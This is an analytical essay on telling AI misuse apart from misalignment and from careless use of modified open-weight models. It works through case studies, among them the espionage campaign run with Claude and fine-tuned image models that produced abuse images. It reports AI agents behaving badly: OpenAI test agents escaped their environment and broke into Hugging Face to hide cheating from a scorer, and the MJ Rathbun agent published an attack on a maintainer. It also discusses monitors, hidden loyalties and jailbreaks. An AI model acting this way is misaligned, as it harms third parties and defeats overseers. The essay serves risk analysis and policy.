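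A lead in capability also doesn't help a laboratory foresee faults that somebody introduces later by modifying a model. The modified model that cleared alarms by cancelling orders might have learned to do this through careless fine-tuning. The laboratory's original model would not behave this way, so monitoring the original would not reveal the fault.

The same author's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026) quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepted that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028. By then, he expected, "an army of superintelligences" with access to American intelligence data would probably discover any terrorists using it. The author answers that this assumes worldwide surveillance,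 which the scenario never mentions and no country could impose alone. The author adds that AI models had begun to offer help with biological weapons before the superintelligences that were supposed to defend against it existed.

Kokotajlo's reply is also limited when the operator is careless, because there is no plot for surveillance to find through purchases, messages or preparations. A medical supplier running a faulty ordering system behaves like any other supplier until the orders disappear.

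### Whether good models can hold off the rest

The researcher who corrected the essay's premise also objected that, even if some people run misaligned models without safeguards, the world is better off if other developers, preferably more powerful ones, have models under control. The controlled models can defend against attacks and compete with the misaligned ones for resources and in research.

Defence makes most sense against attacks such as hacking, where good models can find and repair weaknesses before others exploit them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his views after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some called "Black October". He cites a report that emergency cyber responders were under strain, and thinks this "seems like the system working", with more people and resources going into repairs. But the number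 of vulnerabilities will take a long time to level off. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI also warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare.

It is less clear how a well-aligned model could help with defense when nobody is attacking. A well-aligned model in a laboratory doesn't help a clinic whose supplier uses a less-aligned one, unless someone uses the well-aligned model to check the orders. The clinic could do that, but it would then be paying to protect itself from the risks of its supplier's cheaper model.

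Competition is a better answer to the careless operator, who would take a safer model if it were just as cheap and convenient. The Decoder notes that open-weight models are currently much cheaper to run than hosted ones. If that continues, good behaviour alone won't win over customers who can't observe it.

Another reply is that free weights don't come with the computers to run them, so a small group may be unable to run thousands of copies at once. This limits what one reckless operator could do with a very large model. It limits diffusion much less, because 100,000 firms would each need only enough computing power for their own work.

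### Why punishment and screening achieve little

Criminal penalties are unlikely to deter an office manager who installs a free model to save money, because she intends no crime and doesn't expect an accident. Guest and colleagues recommend criminal sanctions only for people who want to misuse a system. For the dangerous valley, they recommend limits on how many people can deploy risky systems on their own authority, and licensing, which would let a regulator block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts.

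Civil liability is more likely to work, since it could make the firm pay the $1 million its customers would otherwise lose. The switch would then be a bad bargain for the firm too, provided it knew the failure rate and had the money to pay. Many small firms would meet neither condition. Someone would also have to trace the missing insulin to the model and divide the blame between the firm and whoever modified the model.

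Screening users would not exclude the office manager. She has a real name, a real business and no criminal record, so she would pass any identity check. Her requests would pass too, because processing medical orders is a use that providers want. If she downloads the model, she avoids these checks altogether. Monitoring could still catch what the model does, for instance by flagging a mass cancellation, but only if the operator has installed a monitor.

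### Policies for a world of careless operators

This view favours policies that change the models on offer, or the conditions under which people get them, instead of policies that look for bad users. Release standards would require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. To help with careless operators, the tests would have to cover ordinary work as well as requests for weapons, and include versions that users had compressed or fine-tuned in common ways. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models and favours tiered release.

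Safeguards that survive modification would be even more valuable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants American researchers to develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open-weight models, and restraints that users can't easily strip out. The 2026 follow-up essay is pessimistic about this because its author sees no evidence that new training methods will withstand fine-tuning. Removing dangerous knowledge would also do more to prevent deliberate poisoning than accidents, since a model can cancel an order for insulin without knowing anything about pathogens.

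Sites that host or distribute models could refuse uploads that don't name the parent model or include test results. The aim would be to inform well-meaning customers, whereas Hadley asks the same businesses to help find customers with bad intentions. Tracking derivatives would also show which models probably inherited a newly discovered fault, so a site could warn everyone who had downloaded one. A warning is much weaker than a recall, but most operators would have good reason to act on it. The system would not catch uploaders who conceal a model's origins or copies that people share privately.

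Security matters because withholding a model's weights achieves little if someone can steal them. Guest and colleagues want strong protection for the weights of the riskiest systems, partly to keep reckless actors from deploying those systems. The thief might be malicious, but the businesses that later installed the stolen model would mostly want a cheap model.

Hedlin thinks an American ban on open-weight models would make matters worse, because Chinese models would fill the gap abroad. He would rather make safer models cheap and good enough that people choose them. Under his proposal, the US government would promise to pay American laboratories, perhaps tens of billions of dollars in total, for open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. Federal agencies that benefit most from running their own models would favour secure American open-weight ones. The leading closed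 laboratories would consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

These proposals suit the careless operator because she would get a safer model without having to think about safety. But if the criteria reward mainly performance and refusals, the government could pay for a capable model that still clears alarms by cancelling orders. Even a model that passed better tests could still be modified, and someone could soon offer her a cheaper version.

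## The case for dropping the distinction

In his October 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. By misalignment he meant AIs "autonomously deciding to do bad things". He observed that the other speakers that day disagreed about whether AI risk came in three types or four, but all included both of these. The would-be killer in the misuse case wants people dead and the office manager with the free ordering model doesn't, but Ngo thinks this sort of difference will matter less as AI systems do more on their own.

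When an AI model is only a tool, a malicious user has to stay involved, asking questions and acting on the answers. An AI agent can carry out a long task with little supervision, so the user can give it one instruction and walk away. The agent might then break into computers, copy itself and hide its tracks. An agent that took up the same plan because of a fault in its training would do much the same things. Ngo thinks the two processes look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit", and that initial difference may be a poor basis for dividing up threats.

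The case for dropping the distinction is most convincing for hacking, where an agent could do nearly all the work. It is less convincing for the man with the dying cultures, because he has to buy materials and spend months at a bench, during which the police can look for him.

### Where the technical work overlaps

Ngo also argues that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse by technical means will do much of the work needed to address misalignment. He gives several pairs of similar problems, though the problems in each pair also differ in some way.

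| Misalignment problem | Misuse problem | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what a model does | Monitoring what users ask of it | A provider can ban a user, but has to retrain, restrict or withdraw a faulty model |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to a different aim | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model change its behaviour | Somebody planted the backdoor and knows the trigger; nobody may know what causes the other change |
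| Stopping models from passing each other hidden messages that lead to bad behaviour | Stopping jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards | The sender is another model in one case and usually a person in the other |

Monitoring, access restrictions and stress tests appear in Shah and colleagues' plans for both misuse and misalignment, although they keep the categories apart because, they say, handling bad human actors takes very different measures from handling bad AI actors. They describe one test for misaligned models as an extension of a misuse test in which testers play a malicious customer. In the extended version, testers prompt or fine-tune the model to attempt harm itself, and see how far it gets. For mixed cases, such as a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights, they would mostly combine the measures from both plans.

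The difference that remains is whether the provider can trust its own models. It can use a second copy of the model to screen a malicious user's requests, but if the model itself is misaligned, the second copy may have the same fault or cooperate with the first. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) suggests that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they fail in ways related to the task and don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, a model assigned to monitor another won't scheme with it, and many of the same safeguards can work against both threats. The essay accepts that more capable models might start to scheme. A monitor that catches malicious users could then be useless against a misaligned model.

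### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo would replace the two categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. The humans or the AIs might be in charge of such a coalition, or nobody might know which, but Ngo thinks outsiders can usually tackle the problem the same way.

The idea works well for attempts to seize a country. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a few people could use advanced AI to take power, treats this threat as closely analogous to a takeover by AI itself. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. That loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its systems to build hidden obedience to him into the next generation. Each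 generation would then pass it on until systems loyal to him were running military equipment. Searching for such a loyalty is much like searching for a hidden goal that arose by accident. Monitoring AI activity and keeping insiders from tampering with training would help against both.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that leaders who fear a coup may install allies to supervise AI laboratories and act against people they dislike. Their precautions against one group's power grab could then help another group carry one out. Fear of a runaway AI system gives leaders less of an excuse to go after rivals.

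Ngo's definition doesn't cover the insulin case, because neither the office manager nor the thousands of other businesses running the same model are grabbing power. So the idea of a misaligned coalition groups human plots with AI plots but leaves out most of the harm that the diffusion account is about.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, challenges the distinction with an example. Bob can save his struggling company by buying an AI system to plan its strategy. He suspects that if firms keep doing this, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably buys it without hesitating. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping a set of twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. Grace argues that this outcome required both misuse by Bob and misalignment in the AI, and that it is a natural way for an economy to destroy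 the future.

The example shows that one disaster can belong to both categories, but not that Bob resembles a terrorist. Like the office manager, Bob would presumably accept a safer system that was just as profitable, whereas the man with the cultures would turn down an equally clever model that wouldn't help him kill anyone.

### Small actors and large ones

Ngo thinks the size of the actor often matters more than whether humans or AIs are in charge. Ngo points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss the threat as one of terrorists building a weapon with a powerful published model. Withholding the weights is the obvious remedy against small groups, but a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and open models could help other people build defences. If the attacker is a state, more open release might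 therefore be the safer policy.

This reversal depends on further assumptions. The United States and China can train their own strong models, but many states can't, and open weights would help those states' weapons programmes too. The reversal also assumes that defenders need weights they can download, but a vaccine laboratory might do the same work on a hosted model if the provider approved its access. Terrorists also remain a threat even when states are dangerous, so open release makes sense only if the gain in defence against states outweighs the extra help to everyone else. Ngo's example shows more clearly that refusals and account bans hardly affect a government with its own model.

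Size matters for misaligned AI too. Ngo contrasts a misaligned model on a server in the Bahamas with one that a company has deployed to a million people, and with one in use throughout a major military. He connects small actors with the risks of decentralising AI and large actors with the risks of centralising it. He says American Democrats worry more about small actors and Republicans about large ones, and he doesn't want AI safety to split along that line.

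An analysis can take an actor's size seriously without merging misuse and misalignment. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) divides misuse between small and large actors, and treats AI systems with unpredictable or misaligned goals as a separate danger. Windows on Theory also keeps misuse and misalignment separate, but warns that a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from terrorists, but it concentrates power in the hands of those who still have access. Windows on Theory favours narrow restrictions aimed at measured risks. For hacking, where AI will probably help defenders more in the end, it supports putting at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers.

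Careless operators are hard to place on this scale. Each is a small business, but 100,000 of them running the same faulty model can do as much damage as a large organisation, without any of them knowing about the others.

### When obedience helps attackers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some methods of alignment lower one risk while raising the other. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be future AI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. They think a milder version of the same tradeoff might exist for current systems. Their argument has four main premises:

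1. An AGI with goals its designers didn't intend might disempower humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal.
2. Alignment techniques reduce this danger by making the system do what the people who control it want.
3. Anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe with an AGI also needs it to do what they want.
4. Some of the people who use, build or steal such systems will have terrible aims, and there is no reliable way to stop them.

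If all four premises are true, successful alignment makes an AI takeover less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely. The first premise is the most disputed. Some critics expect an AGI to act on many learned habits rather than maximise a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system able to plan would still notice how useful power is, though they grant that some misaligned systems may be much less dangerous than others.

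A comment by Rob Bensinger under Krueger's article supports the third premise. He suggested that the case of a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI should count as an accident, because his wishes make no difference if he can't get the AI to carry them out. But a catastrophe may not require full control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that a partly aligned system could cause one by obeying a single terrible request.

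The conclusion also doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides. An AGI aligned with one company's directors could help them against everyone else, while one aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally would in principle refuse to help some people dominate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but doubt that such alignment would last, because the same techniques would let whoever held the weights align the system with someone else.

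They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its controllers' current goals, from dynamic alignment, where its goals change along with theirs. Dynamic alignment avoids the danger of a system that keeps pursuing outdated goals, but it also makes the system more useful to a controller who turns malicious or a thief who takes the controller's place.

We can test the inference with invented numbers. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a model does each one as instructed 90% of the time. It completes the whole task without a mistake about 12% of the time. If better training raises the figure for each step to 99%, the model completes the task about 82% of the time. An attacker whose plan has twenty steps gains as much as any other user. Now suppose the developer also trains the model to refuse nine in ten harmful tasks. The attacker's chance of success on a single attempt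 falls to about 8%, below the original 12%. If he removes the refusals, it returns to 82%.

So the tradeoff depends heavily on whether models keep refusing harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think they won't, since users keep finding jailbreaks and a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. They infer the effect on misuse from how the techniques work rather than measuring it. Their argument also doesn't apply to every technique. Research on robustness, which aims to keep behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, might reduce misuse without making the model more obedient.

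Without these techniques, companies might build fewer powerful models or deploy them later, because few customers would pay for a model that ignored its instructions. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a related complaint that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. But the basic methods of making models follow instructions are already public, and one laboratory that stopped using them would mostly lose customers to the others.

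Even a limited tradeoff is a problem for Ngo's proposal. Training that makes models more obedient weakens a coalition led by its AIs and strengthens one led by its humans. To predict whether such training will help, a policymaker has to know whether the humans or the AIs are likely to be in charge, and Ngo says knowing this is unnecessary "most of the time".

### Decisions that turn on intent

Another commenter on Krueger's article, zeshen, compared AI with guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while preventing school shootings takes laws and security. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, and that he couldn't recall any writing where distinguishing accidents from misuse had helped. But the distinction does help with several practical decisions about AI.

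Criminal law treats a killing differently depending on whether the defendant intended it, knowingly risked it or was merely careless. Civil law depends less on intent, and victims can often claim compensation without proving that anyone meant harm. But in many legal systems, a stranger's deliberate crime can relieve a careless company of liability, especially if the company couldn't have foreseen it. A developer might therefore be liable when its model cancels a clinic's insulin orders unprompted, but not when the model helps a poisoner. When a model misbehaves unprompted, the threat of punishment has to fall on whoever trained, sold or installed it.

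Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list measures that may lower both risks at once, including clearer liability, slowing the race between developers, risk assessments by outsiders, and identity checks on customers. For a measure that lowers both risks, it matters little whether policymakers merge the categories. Identity checks at firms that rent out computers, for example, might stop a terrorist, and perhaps also an AI system trying to rent machines under a false name.

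The tests a model needs before release also depend on the distinction, unless the model is too weak to cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues apply that exception to both misuse and misalignment. A stronger model needs to be tested for misuse on requests for weapons and for misalignment on ordinary work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want testers to consider misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users. They also want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how malicious or irresponsible people could exploit the method. Guest and colleagues advise governments to support specifically the kinds of alignment work that reduce accidents or misuse.

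Emergency responders can usually act before they know whether anyone intended the harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to remove them whether or not a person had sent them. A hospital whose computers have failed needs working backups whatever the cause. Intent matters again when investigators have to choose between arresting someone and withdrawing a model from all its users.

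## Which incidents fit which threat model

Hugging Face could remove the intruders in July 2026 without knowing who, if anyone, had sent them. Anyone who wants to cite an incident as evidence for one of the threat models needs to know more. Three questions do most of the sorting:

1. Did a person intend the harm?
2. Would the original model, with its safeguards, have allowed it?
3. Did it involve a copy or derivative outside the developer's control?

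The answers to the first and third questions can combine in any way. A malicious person who uses a hosted model commits misuse without any diffusion. If that person uses a modified copy, the incident involves both. When a modified copy does harm that nobody intended, as with the insulin orders, only the diffusion account covers it. If nobody intended the harm and no copy had left the developer's hands, neither account covers it.

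The second question, whether the original model would have done the same thing, helps to show what went wrong. If it would have, copying made little difference and the developer's own safeguards need work. If it would have refused, somebody must have got around the safeguards, removed them or left them switched off. This is usually the hardest question to answer, because it concerns something that didn't happen, and a model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next attempt.

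### Espionage with a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful. Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, is slightly more cautious, calling the attacker "a likely China nexus espionage actor".

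Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

This case is clearly deliberate misuse, because the group intended the harm and used the developer's own hosted model. Claude's safeguards didn't prevent the work at first because the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Keeping Claude's weights private didn't prevent the campaign, but it allowed Anthropic to see what was happening and cut the group off.

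The campaign is weaker evidence for the argument that AI removes a skill barrier. A state can hire hackers, and this group was well resourced, so Claude mainly saved it labour. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this campaign didn't test it.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. This is a small real example of the bad principal problem that Guest and colleagues describe. Claude's unreliability gave the targets some protection, and a more reliable Claude that still accepted the operators' story would have been more useful for spying.

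### What it means to link an attack to AI

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the benchmark of models' willingness to help terrorists, also tracks incidents. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, shared an announcement with the tracker's totals for July 2026. The tracker held over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or other people planning mass violence had used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the announcement links them to more than 70 deaths. Since the tracker includes mass violence in general, some of the killers may have had no political cause.

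An incident is "linked" to an AI tool if somebody used the tool in connection with a plot or an attack. People died in some of these attacks, but the link doesn't show that they would have lived if the attacker had never had the tool. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, try to apply a stricter "but-for" test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. They make exceptions, such as the explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, whose perpetrator had consulted ChatGPT a few days earlier. They wrote that ChatGPT's role "appears to be secondary", but included the case because it was one of the first prominent ones of its kind.

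Other entries in public databases rest on claims that nobody has tested in court. The OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026) concerns a car bomb that killed people in Delhi. India's National Investigation Agency said that the accused had used ChatGPT to get instructions for rockets and explosive mixtures. The entry calls the AI system's role "pivotal", but an AI system wrote the entry, and we don't know whether the accused could have learned the same things elsewhere. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research bombs for an attack in Paris. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious.

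The total number of deaths shows little about uplift. Suppose ten AI-assisted attacks kill 70 people. If nine of the attackers would have killed just as many without AI, and the tenth, who killed five, would have failed, then AI added five deaths. If AI instead helped all ten choose more crowded targets and doubled the number of victims, it added 35. A tracker would record 70 deaths in both cases, and also if bad advice from a chatbot had made some of the attacks less deadly.

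The tracker is more useful for answering the objection that terrorists won't bother with AI. Its more than 30 public cases show that some people planning violence do use it. They don't support the largest claims about misuse, though, because they total just over 70 deaths, far fewer than a pandemic would cause.

In the Las Vegas and Delhi cases, people allegedly got information from ChatGPT, a hosted product with its safeguards in place. So the original model seems to have answered at least some of their questions, perhaps because those questions looked harmless on their own. The tracker's headline figures don't separate hosted models from downloaded ones, so we can't answer the third question for the total.

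### Sexual-abuse images from modified models

The clearest evidence that the spread of AI models helps people misuse them comes from image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, investigated one dark-web forum for *How AI Is Being Abused to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2023). Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a single month. The charity's analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

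According to the foundation, offenders could legally download everything they needed and make as many images as they liked on their own computers, where nobody could detect it. Some had fine-tuned models on pictures of particular children. In 2024 the foundation described one such model, free to download, built to produce new images of a real victim whom police had rescued years before.

The offenders intended the harm, and the copies were beyond any developer's control. The second question is harder to answer, because some early open image models came with weak filters and might have produced some of this material without modification. But an original model would not have been able to reproduce the likeness of a particular private child. The person who made the derivative added that ability, as well as getting past any safeguards the original had. "Removing safeguards" is therefore too narrow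 a description of how modification can help a criminal.

Both threat models fit this case. It is deliberate misuse because the offender wants the images, and prosecution is aimed at people like him. The spread of less-aligned models explains why he doesn't have to build one himself. Someone with some technical skill can make a derivative that thousands of people without that skill can use, and arresting its maker does not take it away from them.

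The case also differs from the bioweapons argument because the model's output is itself the harm. An offender who generates abuse images doesn't need to take any further step, while someone with advice about a weapon still has to carry out an attack.

### The agent that attacked a developer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a human who understood the code to be involved in submitting it. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

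An IEEE Spectrum article in March 2026 treated the case as blackmail, as did daily.dev's summary of it, *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* Blackmail normally involves a threat to do something unless the victim gives in, but this agent published its attack without warning. Retaliation or harassment would be a fair description. Shambaugh makes the more careful claim that the episode gives reason to worry about blackmail by AI agents. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes an "accusatory blog post" that the agent "allegedly" published.

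#### Who ran it, and on what model

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator calls the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator says that they gave the agent very little guidance, usually in messages of five to ten words, and that they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. The Decoder quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

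Nobody has established which model wrote the article. The operator reported switching between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, but didn't name the models. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a computer and on the internet. OpenClaw can run hosted models as well as open-weight ones, so its use doesn't show that a downloaded or modified model was involved.

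The operator's safeguards were mostly a page of plain English describing the agent's personality. The page described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but it also included an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that the page contains no jailbreak. If the published version is accurate, at least one ordinary model would attack a stranger's reputation without being jailbroken.

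#### What is disputed

The main dispute is whether the operator directed the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without being told to, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the article, and 5% that a human wrote it or generated it in an ordinary chat session. The best evidence for autonomy is the activity record in another post on The Shamblog. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the article eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it instructions during that time, and outsiders have no logs of the messages between them.

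It is also unclear where the aggressive instructions came from. The daily.dev summary states as fact that the agent had rewritten its own guidelines and added "Don't stand down", but the evidence for this is thinner than the summary suggests. The personality page included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and Shambaugh considers it a real possibility that the agent did. However, the operator said they didn't know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared, and several other lines contain spelling mistakes that look human.

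The agent's degree of autonomy matters for choosing a remedy, although Shambaugh is right that it matters little to the victim, since targeted harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. An operator who ordered the attack deliberately misused the agent, and the threat of punishment might have stopped them. If the operator ordered nothing, requiring a person to approve public posts would probably have prevented the attack. Shambaugh's proposals, which include making agents traceable to their operators and holding operators liable for what their agents do, would help in both situations.

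If the operator's account is true, the operator at first resembles the office manager in the insulin case. In Critch and Russell's decision tree, the article may have been "worse than expected", but leaving the agent online for another six days looks more like "willful indifference". The case therefore supports the diffusion account's claim that careless operators can cause harm without meaning to. It doesn't clearly support the other half of that account, the spread of less-aligned models, because there is no evidence that anyone had modified the model.

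In a smaller incident that followed, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never spoken. A senior reporter had used AI, which made them up. Shambaugh notes that readers knew whom to blame and that the site and the reporter admitted the error, whereas he could hold nobody to account for the attack on him.

### The breach of Hugging Face

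In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had never intended to release was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

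#### What the agents were trying to do

Early news stories, such as Cameron (2026), *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, described a single agent. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse events between 7 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages without permission. Around 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack.

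OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI adds that the agents had misunderstood the scoring. Its version of the test didn't check how an agent had found an answer, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

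The hardest tasks seem to have triggered this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. When a task seemed impossible and they had plenty of time, many agents kept trying riskier things instead of giving up.

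#### Nobody meant it

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but only inside the test. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. The prompt would be useful to have, because an instruction to succeed by any means would make OpenAI look more reckless, though still not malicious.

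The agents are harder to describe. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In Google DeepMind's terms, the attack looks more like misalignment than a mistake, since some agents saw that they probably lacked permission. However, the first sorting question is only about people, and no person wanted the break-in.

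#### Damage and response

The known damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many users. OpenAI (2026) later reported that its agents had also used accounts on four other services.

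The consequences for OpenAI were larger. It locked away the research model and paused one stage of training for models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold in late August. The company also began requiring closer monitoring of tests with its strongest models.

The answer to the second question is very probably no. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the standard ChatGPT setup can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Even so large a reduction doesn't rule out an attack. If we naively apply a hundredfold reduction to the July attack, seven agents would have taken part instead of 700, and one agent that finds a way in can tell the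 others.

The answer to the third question is "no", although the question is easy to misread. The agents acted outside OpenAI's control, but their weights did not spread. Nobody else had downloaded the research model, modified it or installed it in an office.

So the breach falls outside both threat models. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts it among three major incidents in which agents got out of a restricted environment and did unauthorised things online. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator. In the third, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. Restricting malicious users or downloads would have prevented none of them. The relevant measures concern how developers and testers run their own models.

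The breach is relevant to both threat models, though it is not an instance of either. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and warns that people may deliberately use such models to carry out attacks. The breach makes both predictions more credible because it shows what the models involved can already do.

### The answers side by side

| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Would the original, with safeguards, have allowed it? | Copy or derivative outside the developer's control? | Best fit |
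|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Yes | Yes, until monitoring caught it | No | Misuse of a hosted model |
| Plots and attacks in the Tech Against Terrorism tracker | Yes, if the allegations are true | Apparently, for some requests | Unclear for the total | Misuse, with unknown uplift |
| Abuse images from fine-tuned models | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Diffusion serving misuse |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on a developer, 2026 | Probably not, but disputed | Apparently | Unknown | Careless operator |
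| Breach of Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Very probably not | No | Neither |

No row has a "no" in the first column of answers and a "yes" in the third. That combination would describe a modified or copied model doing serious harm that nobody wanted, which is the central prediction of the diffusion account. Its absence proves very little, because the five cases were chosen as illustrations. But people who think this is the main danger don't yet have an incident as well documented as the espionage campaign or the Hugging Face breach, so they have to rely more on measured rates of bad behaviour and on arguments about scale.

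### Why the record is lopsided

Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on who can detect them. The espionage campaign is public because Anthropic could monitor its own model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. It can also report distillation campaigns against Claude because those run through its accounts. In Malpedia's online library of security research, the page on *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* lists 37 group labels under a single Anthropic misuse report from September 2026. A company that publishes weights and doesn't host the model can't produce a report like that, however much people misuse the model.

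The resulting distortion could be large. Suppose criminals misuse hosted models 1,000 times in a year and misuse open-weight models on private computers just as often. If 5% of the hosted cases become public and only 0.5% of the private ones do, the record will contain 50 hosted cases and five private ones. A reader who trusted this record would conclude that hosted models were ten times as big a problem. We don't know the real percentages, so we can't correct for the difference by multiplying the private cases by ten.

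Private use of a model leaves traces when people share what it produces. The Internet Watch Foundation could count abuse images because offenders posted them on a forum. Someone who asks a private model to help plan a stabbing has no reason to post the answers, and the police may learn of them only if they seize his computer. Images and other shared material are therefore probably overrepresented in the visible misuse of open models. Researchers can also count applications built on models stripped of their safeguards, but that count measures demand and is weak evidence of how much harm follows.

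Providers have reasons to publish some incidents and keep quiet about others. A report on foiled spies shows that a company is vigilant and that its model is powerful. Anthropic ends its account by arguing that the abilities the spies exploited make Claude crucial for defence. That incentive doesn't make the account false. Providers have less to gain from publishing their own failures. Moody writes that OpenAI appears to have known about the German wiki many months before the public did.

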